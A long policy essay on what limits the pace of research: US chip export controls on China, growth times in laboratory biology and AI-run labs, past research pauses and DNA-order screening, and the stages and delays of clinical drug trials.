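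The gap between American and Chinese models is smaller than one would expect from the difference in compute. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and 10% to China. In Tadepalli's formula, research speed depends on compute to the power of 0.45, so a country with a seventh of the compute and equal labour would progress at about 40% of the American pace and fall seven months further behind every year. Chinese developers haven't fallen behind that quickly, presumably because they can rent chips abroad, read published research and train on the outputs of American models (distillation). A follower also needs fewer experiments to find something that a leader has already shown to work.

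### The case that controls work

McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia and that the United States should keep its controls. The production figures support the first claim. Epoch AI roughly estimates that, even with an optimistic expansion of Chinese memory factories, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

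Chinese developers' behaviour also suggests that the chip shortage hampers them. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, failed to complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

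The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all its overseas chips. If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would progress half as fast, a far larger effect than the two to five months that Lifland expects from Amodei's waiting period. But the people who made this forecast may have had reasons to exaggerate, and Moonshot could make each release a bigger improvement. The rule also leaves Moonshot some overseas chips, so the loss would not be total.

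### The case that controls backfire

Critics argue that the controls push Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia to buy from Huawei, which gives more revenue to the industry the controls are supposed to hold back. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least on paper, after the H20 restrictions. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). More customers also find more bugs, which helps Huawei improve its software.

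Chip scarcity may also encourage better algorithms. SemiAnalysis describes how Chinese companies adapted, for example by processing more requests together and splitting the two stages of answering a request between different chips. Such methods could eventually speed up AI everywhere, because other developers can copy them.

When the United States allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Chinese regulators banned purchases of the chip, ostensibly to promote Chinese alternatives. This weakens the argument about self-sufficiency, because by then, at least, China was pursuing self-sufficiency whether or not Washington allowed the sales. Repealing the American rules also wouldn't necessarily end the delay, because a Chinese rule may be blocking the same purchase. Permission to sell the H200 may also change little. Nash reports that the administration approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies,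 but Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s.

The argument is also stronger against chip controls than against controls on machines and memory. Chip controls bring Huawei more orders, but Huawei is already short of memory and can't fill all of them. The other controls limit how quickly Huawei can turn extra revenue into more chips. Chinese firms are developing their own machines, but Epoch AI doesn't expect them to produce advanced printing machines until after 2030.

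### Data that could settle the argument

Nobody can observe a China without export controls, but better data would narrow the disagreement. If scarcity makes Chinese developers more efficient, the compute they need to reach a fixed score on the Epoch index should fall faster than it does for American developers, especially after each tightening of the controls. To test this, researchers would need data on the compute used for experiments and failed runs as well as final training, and would have to analyze models that learned heavily from American models separately.

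Some Chinese developers rent much of their compute abroad, while others mostly use chips in China. If the controls work, the developers that rent abroad should release models less often than the others after the February deadline, or make smaller improvements. If the two groups keep pace, then either renting mattered less than Moonshot fears or developers found a way around the rule.

Researchers could test the argument about self-sufficiency by comparing Chinese factories' investment, memory output and share of usable chips before and after each American rule. Monthly figures would matter most, because a factory planned before a rule can't be a response to it. Even the US government lacks much of this information. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government can't know how China uses compute without something like the customer checks that banks do.

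### Slowing one country is different from slowing AI

If Nvidia can't sell a chip to a Chinese company, an AI company elsewhere will probably buy it, because those companies want more chips than they can get. Suppose chipmakers produce 100 units of compute a year, and controls reduce China's purchases from 20 to 5. Everyone else's supply then rises from 80 to 95. By Tadepalli's formula, AI research outside China would run about 8% faster. If the most capable and therefore most dangerous models are American, they will arrive slightly sooner because of the controls. Controls on chipmaking machines have a similar weakness, because ASML can sell TSMC the machines that China can't buy.

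A longer American lead could still help safety indirectly. If a company or government is willing to slow down only while it stays ahead, a one-year lead lets it slow down for longer than a four-month lead would. That benefit depends on somebody deciding to use the lead for safety, which the export rules don't require.

The controls also show three ways a safety brake could fail. A limit on owning chips is weak if developers can rent them, and BIS took four years to close that gap. If a government announces a limit on a part that can be stored, such as memory, developers will probably buy years' worth before it takes effect. And if officials can trade a restriction away for rare earths, it may end for reasons unrelated to the danger.

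Some tools for enforcing export controls would also help auditors enforce a cap on research compute. The Chip Security Act's location checks could reveal unreported chips abroad. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to run software that can track processors for government audits. Neither measure would cover chips inside the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is.

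## Laboratory biology and the research pauses governments have imposed

Limits on chips slow research that runs on computers. AI systems doing biology research also have to wait for living things to grow. Scientists and governments have paused research more openly in biology than in any other field, so biology shows how such pauses work in practice.

### How long living things take

The table gives typical times under good laboratory conditions.

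| Process | Typical time |
|---|---|
| *E. coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, divides | 20 minutes |
| Baker's yeast divides | 90 minutes |
| The tuberculosis bacterium divides | 20 hours |
| Human cells in a dish divide | about a day |
| Bacteria make a batch of protein | a few hours to a night |
| A mouse pregnancy | three weeks |
| A newborn mouse reaches breeding age | six to eight weeks |
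| A mouse grows old | two to three years |

Cell growth is serial, because a cell has to finish dividing before its daughters can start. Growing a billion cells from one takes about 30 doublings, which is ten hours for *E. coli* and a month for human cells. Extra incubators let a laboratory grow more cultures at once but don't make any of them grow faster.

Planning ahead can avoid some of this wait. A laboratory with a million human cells in its freezer needs only ten doublings to reach a billion, so it waits ten days instead of thirty. A stock of frozen cells doesn't help if the experiment must begin with a single cell, as when a researcher edits one cell's DNA and needs every descendant to carry the edit. Planning saves even less time with animals. A new generation of mice takes about ten weeks, so breeding a trait through five generations takes about a year.

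### What AI-run laboratories have speeded up

In the largest recent demonstration, OpenAI connected its GPT-5 model to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, to make a protein more cheaply by cell-free synthesis, which uses machinery extracted from cells instead of whole cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients. Robots combined them, kept them warm and measured how brightly the protein glowed, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. According to R&D World, the system tested 36,000 mixtures in six months with minimal human intervention. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the cost per gram fell 40% below the previous best and the yield rose by 27%.

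A person preparing a hundred mixtures a day would have needed 360 working days for the handling alone. But AiNews' *GPT-5 Reduces Cell-Free Protein Synthesis Costs by 40% in Autonomous Lab Collaboration* reports that the experiments ran in only six rounds, about one a month. Cell-free reactions usually finish within a day. If these did, the six rounds required less than a week of waiting for reactions, and nearly all of the six months was organisational delay, perhaps for preparing materials, scheduling the robots and improving the system. Later projects could therefore be much faster.

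OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) calls iteration the bottleneck in much of life science and says that autonomous laboratories are built to remove it. Cell-free synthesis is a favourable test because nothing has to grow. If each round had needed a new generation of mice, six rounds would have taken over a year, however quickly GPT-5 analysed the data.

AI also saves time before an experiment starts. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) describes ProtoPilot, which turns a biologist's aim into a written procedure and then into code for laboratory robots. Its developers tested it on 294 tasks based on 98 expert procedures. For one common make of robot, 88.2% of its programs passed the checks, compared with 32.4% for an existing AI tool. The team also ran some procedures in a real laboratory,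 and ProtoPilot corrected those procedures after the results came back.

Suppose a 30-day experiment on human cells consists of five days of planning and analysis, three of handling, six lost to nights and weekends, and 16 of cell growth. If AI and robots reduce everything except growth to a single day, the experiment takes 17 days, a little over half the original time. Further automation could save at most one more day. To shorten the growth period, researchers would have to find a way to learn the same thing from fewer cells or none.

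Automation can also waste the time it saves when errors go undetected. A pipetting robot will complete a procedure without detecting that the biology has failed, and the AI then plans the next round from bad data. An undetected failure wastes a day in cell-free synthesis and months in an animal study. *AEGIS* (2026), which proposes software to catch such errors, cites A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for inorganic materials that made 41 of its 58 targets. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey, concludes that AI-run laboratories can complete the research cycle with a particular set of equipment, but that nobody has yet built a general AI scientist that works unattended.

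### The moratorium of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, might escape and infect people. In April 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg met a small group of scientists at MIT. In a letter published in *Science* that July, they asked researchers everywhere to hold off until an international conference had assessed the dangers. They were mainly concerned about experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, or link bacterial DNA to that of animal viruses.

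The moratorium had no legal force, no inspectors and no procedure for exemptions. Berg (1995), who organised it, wrote that everyone observed it, even though many scientists disliked it. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* makes the same claim in almost the same words, so it may be repeating his account rather than confirming it. Researchers didn't have to register the experiments they gave up, so nobody can say how many the moratorium stopped.

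The pause ended after seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists, along with lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, they agreed that researchers should build containment into the design of an experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk. Most of the work could then resume, with stricter physical barriers for riskier experiments and with bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. European scientists also took part, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes the European Molecular Biology Organization as a key actor in the guidelines that followed on both sides of the Atlantic.

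The organisers had selfish as well as public-spirited reasons for restraint. According to *Trust in Science*, Berg recalled a fear that public debate would lead to crippling restrictions on the field. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts an opposing argument from an earlier Asilomar meeting, where Francis Black of Yale said that safety precautions would delay the control of cancer, and that scientists who believed in that goal should accept some risk.

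Commercial plans went ahead in the meantime. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium, and one of the inventors, Herbert Boyer, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

### The funding pause of 2014

The US government imposed the next pause in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more able to spread among them through the air. Gain-of-function experiments give a virus or microbe new abilities, sometimes to learn which mutations would make it more dangerous in nature.

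The U.S. government's pause stopped work under government contracts but only asked scientists with existing grants to stop voluntarily. It did not cover computer modelling, work on isolated genes, or tests unlikely to make natural viruses more dangerous (U.S. Government, 2014). The head of a funding agency could also exempt research that was urgently needed for public health or national security.

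The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, first identified 18 projects that the pause might affect. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* gives the final number as 21, of which ten later received money through exemptions, so the pause held back about half. It also affected American-funded research abroad. Ron Fouchier, a virologist in the Netherlands, had to put approved bird-flu studies on hold.

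Announcing the pause was easier than deciding which experiments it covered. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes a proposal by the research group EcoHealth Alliance to combine parts of different bat coronaviruses. NIH grant managers sent the proposal to a review committee, which decided that the pause did not apply. U.S. Right to Know campaigns against such research, but its account is based on the agency's own emails. Officials would face similar disputes if they had to decide whether an AI experiment counted as capability research.

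The government had expected its review to take 12 months, but it took 38 because the pause was to last until officials adopted a new policy, and they had no deadline. In December 2017 the health department introduced a framework under which a panel would weigh each project's risks and benefits before it was funded, and NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* ended the pause.

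Some researchers waited even longer. *Research Reviews*, from ASPR, the US health department's office for emergency preparedness, describes two flu projects that had won funding before the pause. The scientists spent the money on other research. The panel reviewed the paused experiments in 2018, and funding resumed in 2019. The panel considered only two more projects before the framework ended, and rejected the parts that would have enhanced a pathogen. In 2023 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the framework didn't fully meet the requirements of effective oversight and that oversight of privately funded work was limited.

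### The order of May 2025

President Trump's executive order of May 2025 went further, requiring agencies to end support for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in certain foreign countries and to suspend it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis, and NIH had flagged 172 more. Tuberculosis seems an odd priority for a rule meant to prevent pandemics. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, notes that the disease spreads slowly and is treatable.

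The new *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) covers every kind of pathogen and bans federal funding for research that could cause serious harm by producing any of seven outcomes, such as easier spread, drug resistance or the revival of an extinct virus. An independent body must review borderline projects, ideally within 90 days. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for life sciences for up to five years. Institutions that take federal money must also report their privately funded work of this kind. The policy only "strongly encourages" institutions that take no federal money to follow similar procedures.

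The 2025 suspensions stay in force until agencies have issued their guidance and the review body is operating. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue the guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. If a suspended project entered review in January 2027 and the reviewers kept to 90 days, it would get an answer in April 2027, almost two years after the order.

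Even the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who urged the government in 2017 to extend its controls to privately funded research, thinks the new rules are worded so vaguely that they could prove either too lax or too strict. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology would rather see investment in safer laboratories and training than a ban on work that could help doctors detect and treat disease.

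### Why biologists complied, and whether AI companies would

Berg's moratorium depended on a small community whose members knew each other and reviewed each other's papers and grants. A scientist who broke it could hardly have published the results without revealing the violation, and an academic gains little from an unpublished discovery. Frontier AI development involves even fewer decision-makers, since a handful of companies have most of the necessary chips and skills. That should make an agreement easier to negotiate. But an AI company can profit from an unpublished discovery by using it in its next product, so colleagues' disapproval would deter it much less.

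The 2014 pause had force because the scientists depended on public money. The funding agency only asked them to pause work under existing grants voluntarily, but they knew they would soon be asking it for more money. A five-year funding ban could close a university laboratory. AI companies get most of their money from customers and investors, so losing government contracts would hurt them but probably wouldn't stop their research. To pause AI research, the government would need a law that applied regardless of who funded the work, or control over something the companies can't easily replace, such as chips.

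The pause on virus research was easier to monitor because work on dangerous airborne viruses needs visible facilities with sealed rooms, filtered air and trained staff. The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research was much harder to monitor because many of the experiments needed only an ordinary laboratory. Large data centres are also easy to find, but an observer can't tell from the buildings which experiments are running inside.

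A pause may disrupt AI research less than it disrupts biology. Pausing an animal experiment can delay it by longer than the pause lasts, because the animals age and the laboratory may have to breed new ones. A company can save a half-trained AI model and continue later from the same point. But biologists had more to gain from a short pause, because in seven months they could agree on containment measures that most of them trusted. If developers can't agree within a similar period on what would make a dangerous AI model safe, they will have to choose between extending the pause and resuming without an answer.

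### Checking orders for DNA

Both the 2014 pause and the 2026 policy exempt purely computational work, so an AI system may design a dangerous virus without breaking either rule, as long as nobody tries to make it. Making it usually requires DNA, which most laboratories order from specialist companies or print on a benchtop machine. At that point, screening software compares each order with known dangerous sequences, and the supplier checks who the customer is.

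American suppliers used to screen DNA orders voluntarily. On 5 November 2026 the White House made screening a condition of federal funding, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains. By October 2027, scientists with federal life-science grants must buy DNA and benchtop DNA synthesizers only from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more DNA letters. New synthesizers must block any job that approved software hasn't cleared. NIST, the US standards agency, will test the software.

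The rule doesn't cover privately funded buyers, so suppliers that serve only them have little reason to pay for screening. 王 (2026) reports further criticisms in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that a buyer could split an order into short pieces from several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will have enough money to do so much work so quickly. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to customers without federal funding.

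Partial coverage can still be useful if an attacker doesn't know where the gaps are. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. One goal is for more than 80% of suppliers to screen their orders and customers. If exactly 80% do, and nine in ten of those recognise a dangerous order, an attacker who picks a supplier at random has a 28% chance of success and risks being reported to the FBI. An attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen will use one of those. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants policies and disclosures to leave potential attackers unsure which companies might let an order through.

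Screening DNA orders can restrain dangerous biology with little delay to legitimate researchers, because software can clear an ordinary order almost immediately. The tuberculosis scientists suspended in 2025 could have continued under a screening rule, with extra checks on the few orders that looked dangerous. Screening doesn't slow AI development, but it may become more valuable as AI improves, because a better design tool is of little use to an attacker who can't get the DNA.

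Screening may also spread abroad more easily than a research pause. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt American screening rules without a treaty, to keep selling to American customers. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures.

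## Clinical trials

A medicine that works in cells and mice may still fail in people, and testing it in people takes longer than all the laboratory work before it. ASPE, a policy office in the US health department, cites a 2016 estimate of 31 months of work before human trials and 95 months of clinical work. If AI eliminated the first 31 months, the total would fall by only about a quarter, from 126 months to 95.

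Trials have also been getting longer. Clinical development took a median of ten years in 2025, matching the longest figure of the past decade, according to *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) by IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers.

### From the laboratory to approval

Human trials usually come in three phases. Phase I tests a medicine in a small group, often of healthy people, to check its safety and see how the body handles it. Phase II tests different doses in patients to see whether the medicine seems to work. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The company then applies for approval, which in the United States comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

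The table separates the causes of delay at each step. The durations of the three phases and the final review are 2020 averages from RAPS's textbook *Fundamentals of Pharmaceutical and Biologics Regulations*. They are measured from one step to the next, so they include the gaps between trials.

| Step | Typical time | Biology | Recruitment and paperwork | Official rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | 31 months | time for harm to appear in animals | choosing and improving the molecule | compulsory animal tests |
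| Permission to begin | 30 days at the FDA, plus ethics review | none | preparing the application | nearly all the wait after filing |
| Phase I | 2.3 years | time for the body to process each dose | finding volunteers | safety checks before higher doses |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | time for the disease to respond | finding patients, planning the next trial | ethics reviews |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | time for the disease to progress and side effects to appear | opening dozens of hospitals and filling them | minimum follow-up, ethics reviews |
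| Final review | 1.3 years | none | answering the FDA's questions | nearly all the wait |

Recruitment takes up much of Phase III. *Changes in key recruitment performance metrics from 2008–2019* (Brøgger-Mikkelsen, Zibert and colleagues, 2022) covers company-funded trials around the world. The median Phase III trial completed between 2016 and 2019 lasted 28 months, up from 22 in 2008–2011. Recruitment took a median of 18 months, up from 13, among the much smaller number of trials that reported it. The typical trial used 64 hospitals or clinics, and the typical site enrolled six patients.

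Recruitment delays for a common disease are organisational, because a company with unlimited money could recruit everywhere at once. For a rare disease, the number of patients limits how quickly a trial can recruit. If 500 people a year develop the disease and a trial needs 1,000 newly diagnosed patients, recruitment takes two years even if every one of them volunteers.

Before a hospital can enrol anyone in a trial, it has to agree a budget with the company and get approval from an ethics board. CenterWatch's *Phase 3 Trials Significantly Rising in Complexity, Says CSDD* reports that Phase III trials took an average of 211 days to get from an approved plan to the first patient's visit in 2016–2021, up from 163 days in the previous five years. Friends of Cancer Research's *Fast to Start, Slow to Scale* surveyed eight drug companies about cancer trials between 2020 and 2025. The first American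 site opened after a median of 124 days, compared with 308 days elsewhere, but companies then needed another 309 days to open three-quarters of their American sites, compared with 34 to 126 days in other regions. The companies blamed slow budget negotiations, repeated local reviews and short-staffed hospitals, none of which is a biological limit.

Companies also lose time between trials. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that these gaps grew by three months in 2025.

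Permission to start a trial comes quickly once a company applies. American law lets a trial start 30 days after the application unless the FDA objects. In Australia, most early trials need only an ethics committee's approval and a notice to the regulator. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, reports that Australian sites can start giving patients a drug about twice as fast as American ones, though this figure comes from informal interviews with industry leaders. Most of that advantage probably comes from simpler preparation, since removing a 30-day wait would shorten a ten-year process by less than 1%.

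### Moderna's 340 days

The COVID-19 vaccines show how far governments and companies can compress this process when they are determined to. China published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020. By 13 January, Moderna and government scientists had settled the design of their vaccine. The FDA authorised it 340 days later, on 18 December, the date given in *Efficacy and Safety of the MRNA-1273 SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine*.

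| Period in 2020 | Days | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January to 16 March | 63 | making, testing and shipping the first batch |
| 16 March to 27 July | 133 | early trials in people and animals |
| 27 July to 15 November | 111 | Phase III, up to the first analysis |
| 15 November to 18 December | 33 | further follow-up, application and review |

Moderna finished its first vaccine batch on 7 February, 25 days after settling the design, and shipped it on 24 February after testing (Moderna, 2020). *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* dates the first injection to 16 March. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only two days.

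Much of the time saved came from overlapping steps. A new vaccine normally takes five to ten years (Humphreys and Eaton, 2021, *Accelerating vaccine trials*). Moderna and Pfizer tested their vaccines on animals and on the first volunteers at the same time. Pfizer combined Phases I and II from late April, and Phases II and III three months later. According to *The quest for more effective vaccine markets*, public money let companies start large trials and build factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked. If a vaccine had failed, governments would have lost much of that money.

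At a meeting in March 2020, most regulators agreed that companies should have animal results before enrolling large numbers of people. Moderna also needed safety and immune-response data from volunteers who had received both doses. The doses were 28 days apart, and antibodies take about two more weeks to build up, so even the first volunteer's results could not have been ready before late April.

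The FDA's main concession was to accept shorter follow-up. It normally wants at least six months of safety data before it licenses a vaccine. For emergency use, it asked that at least half the recipients have two months of follow-up after their last dose. Krause and Gruber, who ran the FDA's vaccine office, explained in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* (2020) that side effects plausibly linked to a vaccine generally start within six weeks. Two months would also give doctors time to examine those side effects and would show whether protection faded almost immediately. The World Health Organization was proposing three months.

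### Waiting for people to fall ill

NIAID's *Phase 3 Clinical Trial of Investigational Vaccine for COVID-19 Begins* (2020) announced the start of Phase III on 27 July. Half the volunteers received the vaccine and half a placebo. Moderna's *Clinical Study Report mRNA-1273-P301* (2025) shows that the main analysis counted only illnesses that began at least 14 days after the second dose, so nobody could contribute a case in the first 42 days. After that, the researchers had to wait for volunteers to catch the virus in daily life.

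Moderna planned its first analysis for when 53 volunteers had fallen ill, but 95 had by the time it took place. NIAID's *Promising Interim Results from Clinical Trial of NIH-Moderna COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020) reports that 90 were in the placebo group and five in the vaccine group. The groups were almost the same size, so the vaccine had prevented about 94% of cases (1 − 5/90) among those who received it.

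The length of such a wait depends on the infection rate. Suppose 15,000 people receive a placebo and 0.3% of them fall ill each month. The trial collects 45 cases a month and reaches 53 in about five weeks. In a country with a tenth as much infection, the same trial would need almost a year. More volunteers would shorten the wait, but the first 42 days would remain.

In Moderna's trial, the wait for infections overlapped with the follow-up for side effects. Moderna (2020) said on 16 November that it expected authorisation to be based on 151 cases and a median follow-up of more than two months. Even if all the cases had arrived in September, the FDA would still have had to wait for the follow-up. Enrolling 30,000 people took 87 days, which added to the delay. If every volunteer had received a first dose on 27 July, two months' follow-up after the second dose would have ended around 24 October.

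### Infecting volunteers on purpose

Researchers can remove the wait for infections by deliberately infecting volunteers, in a human challenge trial. The wait is therefore not a strict biological limit, even though it normally depends on how fast the virus spreads.

British researchers began a COVID-19 challenge trial in March 2021. They put a small dose of the virus into the noses of 36 healthy, unvaccinated people aged 18 to 29. Of the 34 included in the analysis, 18 became infected, and none became seriously ill. At that rate, a trial with 100 vaccinated and 100 unvaccinated volunteers would produce about 53 infections in the unvaccinated group. If the vaccine prevented 94% of infections, the vaccinated group would have about three. The trial would need six weeks for vaccination and perhaps two more for infections to show, compared with the 16 weeks Moderna's trial took to reach its first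 analysis.

In 2020 doctors had no reliable treatment for COVID-19, so deliberately exposing even young volunteers to the virus carried a risk of serious harm. Where an official ethics rule forbids such a trial, the extra wait is a policy delay rather than a biological one, even if the rule is well justified. The rule reflects a choice between a small risk to a few hundred willing people and a longer epidemic for everyone else.

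Challenge trials also take time to prepare, because researchers first have to produce a clean stock of the virus and find a suitable dose. The British team exposed its first volunteers only after the FDA had authorised Moderna's vaccine. A trial of two hundred young people also can't show whether a vaccine protects people in their eighties or causes a side effect in one person in 10,000. So a large safety trial would still have been necessary, and under the two-month rule it would have ended only a little earlier.

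### Slow diseases and large effects

COVID-19 appears within days of exposure, but many diseases take years to do damage. Drugs for osteoporosis, which weakens bones, are slow to test even though scientists predict unusually well which ones will work. Teslo reports that 84% of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58% for all diseases, thanks to a reliable test in rats. Yet each trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion, because researchers have to wait for enough participants to break a bone. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage trials.

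Amodei speculated in an interview that better drugs might shorten clinical trials to about a year. Teslo objected that a drug that is more likely to succeed doesn't necessarily have a faster trial. A company may be almost certain that its drug prevents fractures and still have to wait until enough fractures have occurred among trial participants to prove it.

Better drugs shorten trials if their effects are larger. By a standard formula, a trial with two equal groups needs roughly 42/(ln *h*)² events, such as fractures or heart attacks, to have a 90% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. Here *h* is the risk with the new drug divided by the risk without it. The table applies the formula to 10,000 patients, of whom 2% a year would have an event without the drug.

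| Reduction in risk | Events needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 844 | 4.7 years |
| 50% | 88 | 7 months |
| 80% | 16 | 7 weeks |

These times assume that the drug works immediately, but the benefit of an ageing treatment would build up over years. A person's yearly risk of death doubles roughly every eight years. If a treatment halved the speed of ageing, someone who took it for two years would be biologically one year younger than without it, and their risk of death would be only about 8% lower. After ten years it would be 35% lower. A short trial would therefore miss most of the benefit of even a very good treatment.

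Researchers can avoid some of this wait by measuring something that changes earlier and predicts the outcome, called a surrogate endpoint. A trial can measure bone density instead of fractures, or cholesterol instead of heart attacks. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research which found that the FDA accepted surrogates for about 92% of approvals in blood cancers and about half of those in solid tumours, and that blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment. Humphreys and Eaton describe how a company that adapts an approved vaccine to a new variant can compare antibody levels instead of waiting for thousands of volunteers to be exposed to the virus.

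A surrogate can also mislead. In the late 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting them to prevent sudden death. A trial of about 1,500 patients found that the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but 63 patients taking them died, compared with 26 on placebo. Researchers therefore have to check each surrogate against real outcomes, which requires data from old trials with long follow-up. AI could speed up that analysis if it had the data. The effort to get bone density accepted as a surrogate for osteoporosis took 12 years, and Teslo blames scattered company data, weak funding and an opaque official process more than scientific difficulty.

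### How AI-designed drugs have fared

AI has so far improved a drug's chance of passing its first trial but hasn't made trials noticeably faster. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) compares small companies' AI-assisted drugs with other drugs from similar companies. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-assisted drugs succeeded in Phase I, substantially more than the other drugs. In Phase II they did about as well as the others, and too few have been through Phase III to compare. The sample is small, and success rates across the industry haven't changed.

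This pattern makes sense if AI is currently better at designing molecules than at understanding disease. Most of the companies used AI to design a drug against a target that biologists already knew. A better-designed molecule should be safer, which helps in Phase I, but it won't help patients in Phase II if the target turns out not to affect the disease.

Insilico Medicine used AI both to find the biological target and to design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. In a 12-week Phase II trial with 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on placebo lost 20. This is encouraging, but only 18 patients received the highest dose, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years.

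Another company, Recursion, tested REC-994, an existing compound that its AI had matched to a disorder of blood vessels in the brain. In a trial of 62 patients, brain scans after a year hinted at a benefit. Longer follow-up didn't confirm it, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025.

A higher success rate is valuable even if trials take as long as before. If Phase I success rose from 50% to 75% and nothing else changed, 50% more drugs would reach patients from the same number of candidates, although none would arrive sooner. AI probably needs more human data to improve success in Phase II. Teslo therefore wants many more small early trials, because models trained mainly on cells and animals learn human biology imperfectly. But these trials also take time, so AI drug design would still get slow feedback.

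### The American experiment with faster reviews

In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers that would cut the final review from 10–12 months to one or two months for medicines that served national priorities, such as affordability or domestic manufacturing. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) counts 22 drugs with vouchers and 12 approvals by November 2026. Several drugs were approved at least eight months sooner than they otherwise would have been. They include the first gene therapy for genetic hearing loss and the first pill of its kind for lowering cholesterol.

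The FDA kept its legal standards for safety and efficacy. It saved time by accepting parts of an application as they became ready, talking to companies more often and convening a panel of senior officials. Much of the normal review time is therefore policy delay that an agency can remove without changing what a company has to prove. But reviewers still need time to examine the evidence. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's new-drugs office, called the one- to two-month timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. Critics also suspected that the government was favouring companies that met President Trump's demands, for instance on prices.

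The voucher pilot may already be over. McGovern cites a Reuters report that the FDA has shelved it and has issued no vouchers since its commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May. The health department says the pilot is continuing. The FDA would have trouble speeding up every review anyway, because it had more than 1,000 open jobs in November after losing many staff the year before (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

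Even a permanent scheme that saved ten months would shorten the 10.5-year process in the RAPS figures by only 8%.

### Slower AI, faster medicine

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, the June 2026 essay in which Amodei proposed aircraft-style testing for AI models, also argued that governments should approve medicines faster. In fields that AI accelerates, Amodei worries more that regulators will hold up good products than that they will overlook dangers. Drug agencies assume that most candidates don't work and that many are unsafe. If AI produces far more candidates, and better ones, a process built on those assumptions could jam.

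These two positions are compatible. Drug regulators have decades of experience and can stop a trial after it harms a few patients, while AI regulators are just starting, and a dangerous model could harm people who never chose to use it. Still, Anthropic sells AI to drug developers and would benefit from faster approvals.

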